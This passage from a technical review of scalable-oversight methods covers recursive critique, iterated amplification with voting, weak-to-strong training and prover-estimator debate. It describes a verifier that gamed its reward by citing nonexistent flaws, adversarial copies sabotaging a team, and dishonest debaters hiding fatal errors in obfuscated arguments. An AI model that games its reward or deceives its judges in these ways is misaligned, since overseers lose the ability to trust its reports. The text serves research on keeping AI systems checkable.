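| Math, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

When people judged people, accuracy rose with each order of critique. Three other tasks, which stopped at the second order, showed the same pattern. Part of the gain came from extra effort, since a second-order critique requires two answers and two critiques before it. Wen and colleagues therefore compared second-order critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took the same total effort. The second-order critiques were 0 to 4 points more accurate, depending on the task. A single question changes accuracy by 1.6 points, so the experiment detected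 little benefit from the recursive structure itself.

When people judged models, accuracy rose up to the second order in three of the four settings and then fell. The falls were only one to three questions, too few to show that a third order does harm, but they don't support the idea that evaluation keeps getting easier. People were usually more accurate than the AI output they had just read, though in two of the twelve comparisons they would have done better to accept it.

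Wen and colleagues also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because uniform answers would give the critics nothing to compare. But a hierarchy of a model's copies would be most likely to fail on questions the model always gets wrong, so the experiment leaves out the most dangerous shared errors.

Models did worse as higher-order critics. On difficult science questions, Google's Gemma 2 was right 19.7% of the time when answering directly, 24.4% after one critique, and 22.6% after second- and third-order critiques. Qwen2.5's accuracy on math rose slightly with each order, from 31.7% to 35.9%. The figures are low because the researchers tested only questions the models usually got wrong.

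Higher orders added so little because Qwen's critique almost always accepted whatever the two answers agreed on and did little better than chance when they disagreed. It was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 1.1% when both were wrong, and 55.5% when one was right and one wrong. At these rates, a critique of two independent answers that are each right 80% of the time would be right 80.8% of the time. The third-order figures were almost the same.

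Training a model specifically to check critiques can work better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on whether the score matched an expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which checked whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They then included the meta-verifier's judgment in the verifier's reward.

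Checking the verifier with a meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. The quality figures come from the meta-verifier itself, so they could include some overoptimization of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured.

Shao and colleagues later used the two systems to label new training data. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on whether the flaws it reported were real. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed no flaws, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and quality checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, a proof whose flaws were missed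 in every run would still be labeled correct, and training on it would teach the next verifier to miss those flaws too.

The results suggest that this did not happen often enough to prevent progress. The final model wrote and checked its own proofs, and human experts graded the best ones. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. However, proofs have unusually clear standards, and the hierarchy began with thousands of problems for which experts could supply reliable labels.

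Studies from 2026 test parts of the idea without repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment. *AudioRSI* (2026) reports that, for training on questions about audio, recursive self-critique combined with checks of the final answer made a better reward than the checks alone or the checks combined with a fixed judge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger one, provided that a filter removed misleading critiques.

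*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) supports the assumption that critique is easier than answering. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but reached the right verdict in 95.3% of its critiques. The 95.3% figure combines catches and false alarms, though, and the break-even point depends on each separately. If 95% of the answers under review had the same correct verdict, a critic that always gave that verdict would do about as well.

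Two other studies do separate the errors, and suggest that recent models are too likely to let flawed work pass. In every pairing of models tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged 908 criticisms of scientific papers. It dismissed 41 that two experts considered correct and accepted 13 that both considered incorrect. A checker with this tendency would remove false alarms from a hierarchy but also discard some valid criticisms.

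### People who trust the assistant

The calculation must also include the person who judges the critic's report. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people evaluate a model that they know is usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants knew much about. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered exactly three quarters of the questions correctly.

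In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read arguments by the model for both answers. This group reached 73% and the other 69%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned.

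The second study gave 106 people more time and better tools. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the internet for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, which may explain why the list made no difference.

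After researching the model's answer, people were on average more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms several true statements in an answer may trust its conclusion even though the mistake is in a statement they never checked.

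Another possible explanation is that the questions that misled GPT-4 also had misleading evidence online. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, so the assistance did not noticeably raise or lower overall accuracy. But the group was small and its members' results varied widely, with two of them doing better than all 106 assisted participants.

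Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants overall may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its evaluator can.

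Other experiments also found that an assistant helps people most when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the top answer was right. When the top answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

The danger in a hierarchy is that the human gives a verdict without really checking the assistant's. Suppose a person accepts correct advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 85% of the time. If the assistant is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, the person is also right on 75%. As a critic, this person catches 15% of errors and overturns 5% of correct verdicts, so the break-even point is an assistant error rate of 25%. If the assistant's accuracy improves to 95%, the person's rises only to 91%. The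 carry-over is 0.8, and the next reward model is trained on most of the assistant's mistakes as if they were human judgments.

A critic partly counteracts this by pointing the person towards a possible flaw. But when it reports nothing, people may take that as approval, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Withholding the assistant's verdict avoids this problem but may also remove the benefit of its help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's verdict on a factual claim, along with its evidence and reasoning, did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong. Showing people only the search results did no harm in those cases, but it also didn't help when the model was right, possibly because people ignored the results.

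## Voting among copies in iterated amplification

A hierarchy can have several copies of an agent answer the same question and vote, instead of relying on a critic to find mistakes. Christiano proposed this for iterated amplification, where he expected even tiny failure rates to grow quickly. Voting can remove rare, random failures, but it doesn't help with questions that mislead every copy. How far those errors spread depends partly on whether an agent trained on flawed answers reproduces the flaws.

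### How the copies train a stronger agent

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person, $H$, and an agent, $X$, that answers at random. To answer a hard question, $H$ splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of $X$ and combines the answers. For example, to compare two designs for a transit system, $H$ might ask which would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. Training then teaches $X$ to predict $H$'s final answer without splitting up the question. With the improved copies, $H$ can answer slightly harder questions, and those answers become the next training data.

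In recursive reward modeling, a reward model learns from the assisted person's judgments, whereas in iterated amplification $X$ learns to imitate the assisted person's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications of iterated amplification would also need a learned reward.

They tested the method on five small computational problems, with a program in place of the person. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and $X$ has to compute where an item ends up after up to 63 steps. To find the result of 32 steps, the program queries $X$ for the result of 16, then for the result of 16 more from there. $X$ learned all five problems with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

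Accuracy fell slightly with depth because $X$ was always less accurate than the team it was learning to imitate. The team was also slightly less accurate at one depth than $X$ was at the depth below, because it needed several correct answers from $X$ at once. If the team needed two answers per question, its error rate would be about twice that of $X$ at the depth below. If $X$ also added 0.1 percentage points of error at each of five depths, its error rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%.

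In another problem, finding the shortest path through a network, the program checked whether the first step $X$ proposed existed in the network, and tried another if it didn't. This stopped some errors from moving up, but only because the program could always look up the true connections.

### How a tiny failure rate grows

Christiano described the danger in 2016. He worried less about ordinary mistakes than about agents that turn against the user. In his model, each copy behaves as intended with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and acts as an adversary with probability $\varepsilon$, and one adversary is enough to spoil the team's answer.

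Suppose a team combines ten decisions and each is bad 1% of the time. The result is bad 9.6% of the time. If a new agent learns to imitate the team, failures included, and ten copies of that agent form the next team, the failure rate after $n$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{10^n}$$

A failure rate of one in a million becomes 9.5% after five rounds, 63% after six and more than 99.99% after seven. The arithmetic is the same as for false fails in the all-must-pass tree, but here the result is harmful output instead of rejected work.

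The assumption that one bad part ruins the whole result is too pessimistic for many ordinary mistakes. For example, an error in a report on a novel's spelling seldom changes the overall evaluation of the novel. The assumption is more reasonable for an adversary, which would choose the mistake that does the most damage.

### A vote among three agents

Christiano's remedy, which he called reliability amplification, draws three agents at random from the available distribution and lets them talk for a while. Each agent proposes an action, then marks every proposal it finds acceptable. The procedure picks the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

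| Adversaries among the three | Probability | At $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1-\varepsilon)^3$ | 97.03% | good |
| One | $3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2$ | 2.94% | depends on the vote |
| Two or three | $3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$ | 0.03% | bad |

Let $s$ be the probability that a lone adversary's proposal wins. For small $\varepsilon$, the new failure rate is roughly

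$$\varepsilon' \approx 3s\,\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$$

If the two good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the adversary wins a third of the time and the vote doesn't reduce the failure rate. If they always recognize each other's proposals, $s$ is zero and only the second term remains. This is the best three agents can do, because two adversaries outvote the third. Christiano writes this best case as a reduction from $\varepsilon$ to $O(\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, it gives a failure rate of 0.03%.

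Christiano expected most real cases to fall in between. If $s$ is 10%, a failure rate of 1% drops to about 0.3%, and each later vote removes about 70% of what is left. Voting is still useful in this case because repeated votes can make the rate very small.

Ordinary redundant computing takes a majority vote among identical calculations, which works because there is one correct answer. Many questions have several good answers, so good agents also have to agree on one. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and no amount of voting reduces the failure rate below 1%.

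Longer tasks make agreement harder. Suppose three agents each outline a different novel and the vote selects one outline. Perhaps only the agent that wrote it knows how the plot should end, so if that agent fails in chapter 10, the others can't take over. Christiano concluded that the agents would need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The agents also need similar abilities. If the lone adversary is much more intelligent than the other two, it might persuade them to accept its proposal. Even if they reject that proposal, it can make them more likely to choose one of their own that has a flaw too subtle for them to see. Arguing also leaves the agents less time to think about the answer itself.

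Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use a simpler vote that doesn't require a shared plan. Several language models check one finished output, and if too few approve it, the system generates another. Suppose 10% of outputs are bad, all three checkers must approve, and each checker approves 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If the checkers judge independently, about 0.015% of accepted outputs are bad, compared with 1.2% if all three always give the same verdict.

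### The cost of reliability

Voting makes an agent more reliable but less capable, while combining copies into a team does the opposite. Christiano wanted a cycle of the two that improves both. Let $R$ be the factor by which one vote divides the failure rate, and $\Delta$ the capability it costs. Let $R'$ be the factor by which one round of teamwork multiplies the failure rate, and $\Delta'$ the capability it adds. Undoing the damage from one round of teamwork takes $\log R' / \log R$ votes, each costing $\Delta$. The cycle therefore comes out ahead if

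$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

Suppose teamwork adds 3 units of capability but multiplies the failure rate by ten, and each vote reduces capability by 1 unit. If a lone adversary wins 10% of votes, $R$, the factor by which each vote divides the failure rate, is about 3.3. Restoring the original failure rate then takes 1.9 votes, which leaves a net gain of 1.1 units. If the adversary wins 20% of votes, $R$ is about 1.7, and restoring the original rate takes 4.5 votes, which removes more capability than teamwork added.

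In the best case, $R$ isn't constant, because squaring a small number reduces it by a larger factor than squaring a large one. Suppose it takes three rounds of teamwork to make up for the capability lost in a vote, and each round multiplies the failure rate by ten. A failure rate of $\varepsilon$ before one vote becomes about $3{,}000\,\varepsilon^2$ before the next. The rate falls only if $\varepsilon$ is below one in 3,000, or about 0.03%. Starting from 0.01%, it falls to 0.003% after one cycle and 0.0003% after two. Starting from 0.1%, it rises to 0.3% and then to 2.7%.

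Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that some procedure would meet his condition, but he had no measurements of the four quantities. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training method limits how low the failure rate can go, as faulty vote counting did in von Neumann's circuits.

Iterated amplification has one practical advantage over those circuits, which roughly tripled in size with each level of depth. Each round ends by training one fast agent to imitate the whole procedure, so the extra copies don't multiply from round to round.

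### Questions that mislead every copy

A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the scheme assumes a small probability of failure on every input. On any question where the agents are very likely to fail, the vote makes failure even more likely, as it did for the earlier evaluators who were wrong 60% of the time. Another reader observed that three identical agents can't be usefully combined. Christiano confirmed that his definition requires a benign agent to behave well on all inputs.

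The commenter then asked where the remaining failures would come from. It is hard to see why an agent that behaves well on every input would fail at all. Language models do sometimes fail this way, giving a good answer to a prompt on one run and a bad one on the next. But how often they fail varies with the prompt, so a vote would help on some questions and do harm on others.

Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. For example, a clever argument might persuade an agent to sabotage the team, and ten copies that read the same argument would all become saboteurs. Security amplification therefore aims to make such inputs harder to find.

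His idea was to break a question into pieces so simple that none of them could contain an attack. No agent would see the whole input. One might see a single word and answer questions about it, while another worked out how the words fit together. He measured the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person inventing questions in various ways would come up with $Q$. Each split has to discard enough of the original question to make the piece simpler. By his estimate, if a question has 16 pieces, each piece must omit about five bits of information, so that it could have come from at least 32 equally likely questions.

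The simplest pieces must also be safe. Christiano estimated that ten people could invent about two million test questions a year, and that searching deliberately for attacks would be 10 to 1,000 times more efficient than testing at random. He felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that $10^{30}$ contain none.

Splitting questions so finely also destroys some abilities. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it worse, and after enough splitting the team might only be able to look up individual words in a dictionary. Ought's judges had a similar problem when they saw only short quotes from a review.

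In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He suggested, among other possibilities, that amplification might magnify some kinds of error that nobody could easily control. A winning comment argued that dividing a system into small pieces doesn't make it secure. Systems that can answer general questions tend to be able to run any program, so an attacker might get the team of agents to run a harmful one even though no single agent sees anything suspicious. Hackers do something similar when they build an attack entirely out of fragments of a program's own code. Limiting what each agent sees could make the attack harder to notice.

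The comment shows that counting safe pieces is not enough, though it doesn't show that such attacks would be easy to find. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible, but that this way of splitting up inputs clearly couldn't work on its own.

### Imperfect copies

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky raised a different problem, which arises when an agent learns to imitate a person or team. He granted that a perfect imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person and would avoid the hidden side effects he had illustrated with the Rubik's Cube program. But he wanted to know how quickly this guarantee weakens when the imitation is imperfect.

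He answered that it depends on the kind of imperfection. An agent that behaved exactly like Christiano, only slightly less intelligent, would probably be fine, but one that only passed for human could differ from a human in any way that people fail to detect. Iterated amplification builds teams of these copies and trains imperfect copies of the teams, so the good qualities of the original person have to survive many rounds.

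Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone takes more ability than performing well. Building a Go program that beats the master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games scholars can't distinguish from his. An AI that could faithfully imitate people's thinking would therefore already be very powerful, and developers would need some other reason to trust it.

Another objection was that an amplified team has no outside standard for its answers. A program like AlphaGo can learn from its own searches because the rules of Go determine who won. An amplified team can only judge for itself whether its answers are improving, so nothing external would correct it if it judged wrongly.

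Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He expected the copies to make plenty of mistakes and wanted to ensure that those mistakes made them less competent, not malicious. For this he relied on an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can examine its internal workings, and on methods for finding situations in which the agent would behave badly or proving that there are none. He conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers.

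They also discussed using a very large number of copies. Yudkowsky understood an earlier suggestion to mean that developers would train a million varied predictors, look for questions on which they disagreed, and eliminate the predictors that turned out to be wrong. Christiano saw ways to reduce the overhead, but he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought even a tenfold slowdown probably would be. By then he had also become pessimistic about training such a large ensemble in a compressed form.

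Christiano distinguishes between incompetent and malicious copies. Voting among separate runs of one model can correct random mistakes, but if training gives the model a harmful goal, every run has it and voting offers no protection. The approach then depends on the overseer noticing the harmful goal. Christiano said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either of his two safeguards proved impossible. Neither side settled how much alignment an imperfect copy loses, and Christiano wanted to use experiments to resolve their disagreement about splitting up intellectual work.

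### Learners that are more reliable than their overseers

Errors might also fade during training, without any vote. Christiano noted that reinforcement learning already offers some protection. If an overseer gives the wrong verdict at random 1% of the time, a harmful action earns an average reward of 0.01 and a good one 0.99, so the agent still learns to avoid the harmful action. An agent that imitated the overseer's own actions would also copy the 1% that were bad. But if the overseer approves a particular harmful action every time, the reinforcement learning agent learns to take it.

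Richard Möhn set out to measure these effects. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan, funded by Christiano, to add overseer failures to the code that Christiano and colleagues had used and see when the overall failure rate rises or falls. One encouraging result in the first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, was that the learner became more reliable than its overseer, which in this setup was itself a team of the learner's copies.

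Christiano and colleagues had seen the opposite, with $X$ always less accurate than its team. The two results are consistent if the added failures were random. A learner that sees many similar questions can pick up the usual answer and ignore occasional deviations. Without added failures there is little noise to ignore, and the learner's own mistakes make it worse than the team.

Möhn acknowledged that the experiment gave few insights because the model was tiny and the tasks were easy. He said most of the other results only confirmed what he already understood or were useless because of his own mistakes. He had planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, which would have been closer to recursive reward modeling, but he left AI alignment research in 2020.

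### Students of weaker models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a single training step on much larger models at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small one's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

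$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is one half. A student that only imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues explained that the strong model has already learned much of what it needs, and the weak labels only have to bring this out. The small model failed on particular kinds of examples rather than at random, so this result is stronger evidence than Möhn's.

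But the results were much poorer on reward modeling, the task a hierarchy of reward models would depend on. No method worked consistently in all settings. Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup might be too easy, for two reasons. Their large models had probably not learned to imitate small models, but future models will know very well how people behave and could copy human errors more readily. The large models had also seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining, whereas superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out.

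These models are now old, and most of the newer work is theoretical. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier research:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is zero in the ideal case. With a teacher error of 0.20, a misfit of 0.05 and a remainder of 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.16, and this guaranteed improvement over the teacher comes entirely from the misfit.

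Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show which errors those are for a simplified, linear kind of student. They divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part it can't, $e_{\perp}$. In the main case, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + A$$

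where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student therefore inherits every error it can represent, however small, and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 if the largest errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 if they don't.

This also explains why random slips are easier to remove than systematic misunderstandings, which usually follow a pattern that a student could learn. If the supervisor and student are copies of the same network, the student can represent almost any mistake its supervisor makes, so the theory predicts little filtering. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found larger gains when the supervisor and student had made different mistakes.

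The models' predictions alone aren't enough to tell whether training will help. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors and students make exactly the same predictions but the correct answers differ. Training on one supervisor raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels. A hierarchy would thus need a few reliable judgments at its upper levels too, where they are hardest to get.

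A student can also avoid errors if its training stops early. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple networks in which the student learns the broad pattern before the teacher's mistakes. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can be about the square of the teacher's, which they prove is the lowest it can be. With errors scaled so that an untrained student scores 1, a student whose teacher has an error of 0.1 could have an error of about 0.01. If training continues to the end, the student reproduces the teacher.

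The square resembles the best case for Christiano's vote without requiring copies to agree, but it requires a much larger student and a well-chosen stopping time. When the correct answer combines simple and complex patterns, their best stopping times can conflict, and the improvement can be smaller.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories all gave the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) or early stopping. In iterated amplification, each new agent might be the same size as the last, in which case it would lack the advantage of greater capacity.

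Several other papers describe errors that training doesn't remove. In the linear model of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out much of the teacher's noise but is still limited by what the teacher can't represent. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the data let them correct those mistakes, and that confidently wrong labels do far more damage under distribution shift. It proposes using the weak teacher's internal representations to learn which of its labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with shared biases, and suggests retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This presumably works only if the student is less confident where it has absorbed the bias.

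*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training a strong student to directly imitate weaker models pulls it towards their level and damages its existing abilities. Its method instead compares a stronger and a weaker model and teaches the student only the difference between them. Burns and colleagues had started from models without specialized training, which may have had fewer abilities to lose.

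## Debate over claims broken into subclaims

In most of the methods so far, a person or a model judges every part of the tree, so every part can add a mistake. In debate, a person judges only one leaf. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that together support it. A second system, the critic, picks a subclaim that it considers false. The prover then splits that subclaim, and the two systems repeat these steps until the disputed subclaim is small enough for a person to check. If the person judges that subclaim to be true, the prover wins. Otherwise, the critic wins. Training rewards each system for winning.

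### Why one path can be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a looser form of the method, in which two systems take turns making short statements and a person decides which one gave the most true, useful information. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the person can judge the debate without comparing beaches or temperatures.

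A complete answer would cover every argument and counterargument, which is far too much to read. But if both debaters always make their best move, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and get a fair idea of who is better.

The recursion is exact when the claim is a count of prime numbers. Suppose the prover claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It must also state how many are below 512. If it correctly answers 97, its total implies 76 primes in the upper half, which has only 75. The critic then picks the upper half, and the prover must split that range too. The critic can always pick a half with a wrong count, so after ten rounds the prover has made a false statement about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction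 and test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds one round.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge only has to do quick calculations. The result relies on the same alternation of moves and replies as the minimum and maximum trees described earlier.

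Debate greatly lowers the false fail rate of the all-must-pass tree with a width of five and a depth of three. Suppose the judge gets 2% of leaves wrong at random. If the root claim is true, the false fail rate is 2%, compared with 92% when all 125 leaves have to pass. If the root claim is false and the critic always knows which subclaim to pick, the false pass rate is 2%.

The improvement for true claims depends on the judge's mistakes being random. If instead 2% of leaves reliably mislead the judge and the critic can recognize them, the critic steers the debate to one of these leaves whenever the tree contains any. That happens 92% of the time if such leaves occur independently. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could show where this is true.

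### Flaws that neither side can find

False claims are also a problem if the critic can't find the flaw. If one of 125 leaves is false and the critic picks a path at random, it reaches the false leaf 0.8% of the time.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that human debaters ran into this problem. The team had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning later. But a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

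Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and supports this with two subclaims: it has none below some number $X$, and it has none above $X$. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false. The honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and no efficient method for doing so is known.

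Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would make a real debate fail. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find the flaw is weak evidence that there is none. But they couldn't find a similar way to tell honest from dishonest arguments about physics.

They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for two subclaims, "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$." Because $F$ is false, the first subclaim is false if $A$ is false, and the second is false if $A$ is true. Exactly one is therefore false, and identifying it requires finding out whether $A$ is true. With slightly different wording, the debater can split each subclaim again so that a true subclaim produces two true ones, and a false subclaim produces one true and one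 false. Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 final subclaims, one of which is false. Checking 50 at random would find it less than 5% of the time.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments can also have this form. Two honest arguments about physics had around 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a leaf.

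Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument can be trusted only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. Barnes added in a comment that iterated amplification has an equivalent problem when a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer. Recursive reward modeling would have the same problem if an assistant had to evaluate something beyond its abilities and nobody could tell.

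### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the second system, now called the estimator, an easier job. It estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the false one. The researchers compare this to code review, where a reviewer may not find a bug but can often tell where bugs are likely. The prover then has to show that the estimates are wrong. If neither system can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

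Let $q$ be the number of subclaims in each split, $d$ the depth, and $\rho$ the stability that the protocol assumes. The debate has six steps:

1. The prover answers the root question with yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer with that probability, and the prover earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if it matches the prover's own.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
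3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random with those probabilities, and the combination rule turns it into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the current claim. If the prover called the earlier estimate too low, it earns the verdict minus the estimate, multiplied by the stake for that level. If it called the estimate too high, the sign is reversed. If it called the estimate about right, it earns nothing.
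5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At a leaf, the prover again says in which direction the estimate is wrong, but this time human judgment supplies the verdict.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The stake at level $k$ is $1/\rho^k$, where the root is at level $d$ and the leaves are at level 0. With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of three, the first reward is 1/256 of a point, and the stakes that follow, from root to leaves, are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

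Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator answers that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits its estimate that the whole claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. Each subclaim now has an estimate of 90%. If the prover picks one and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 times the stake when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 times the stake when it is false. On average this comes to

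$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

In general, the estimate for a true subclaim is off by only $1/q$. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way one level down, the estimate there is off by at most about $1/q^2$. The prover can benefit only if it knows more about the flaw's location than the estimates account for.

The growing stakes protect an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. Suppose the root claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of only 10%, an error of 0.9. This lowers the prover's first reward by 0.9/256 on average. The prover then says the estimate is too low. If the estimator gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, the verdict comes out true and the prover gains 0.9/64, four times what it lost.

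The estimator can delay this penalty by misjudging the subclaims too. But with $\rho = 4$, an error of 0.9 on the root claim requires an error of at least 0.225 on some subclaim, and the prover picks that one. At the next two levels, the error can shrink to 0.056 and then 0.014, but the stakes rise fourfold at each level. At whatever level the estimator stops misjudging claims, it loses at least 0.9/64 of a point, and at the leaf human judgment reveals any remaining error.

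### Stability

This argument works only if a large error in a claim requires a reasonably large error in some subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition $\rho$-stability. Let $M$ be the combination rule, $z$ the correct answers to the subclaims, and $z'$ a random set of answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ above zero and every such random set,

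$$P\big[M(z') \neq M(z)\big] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

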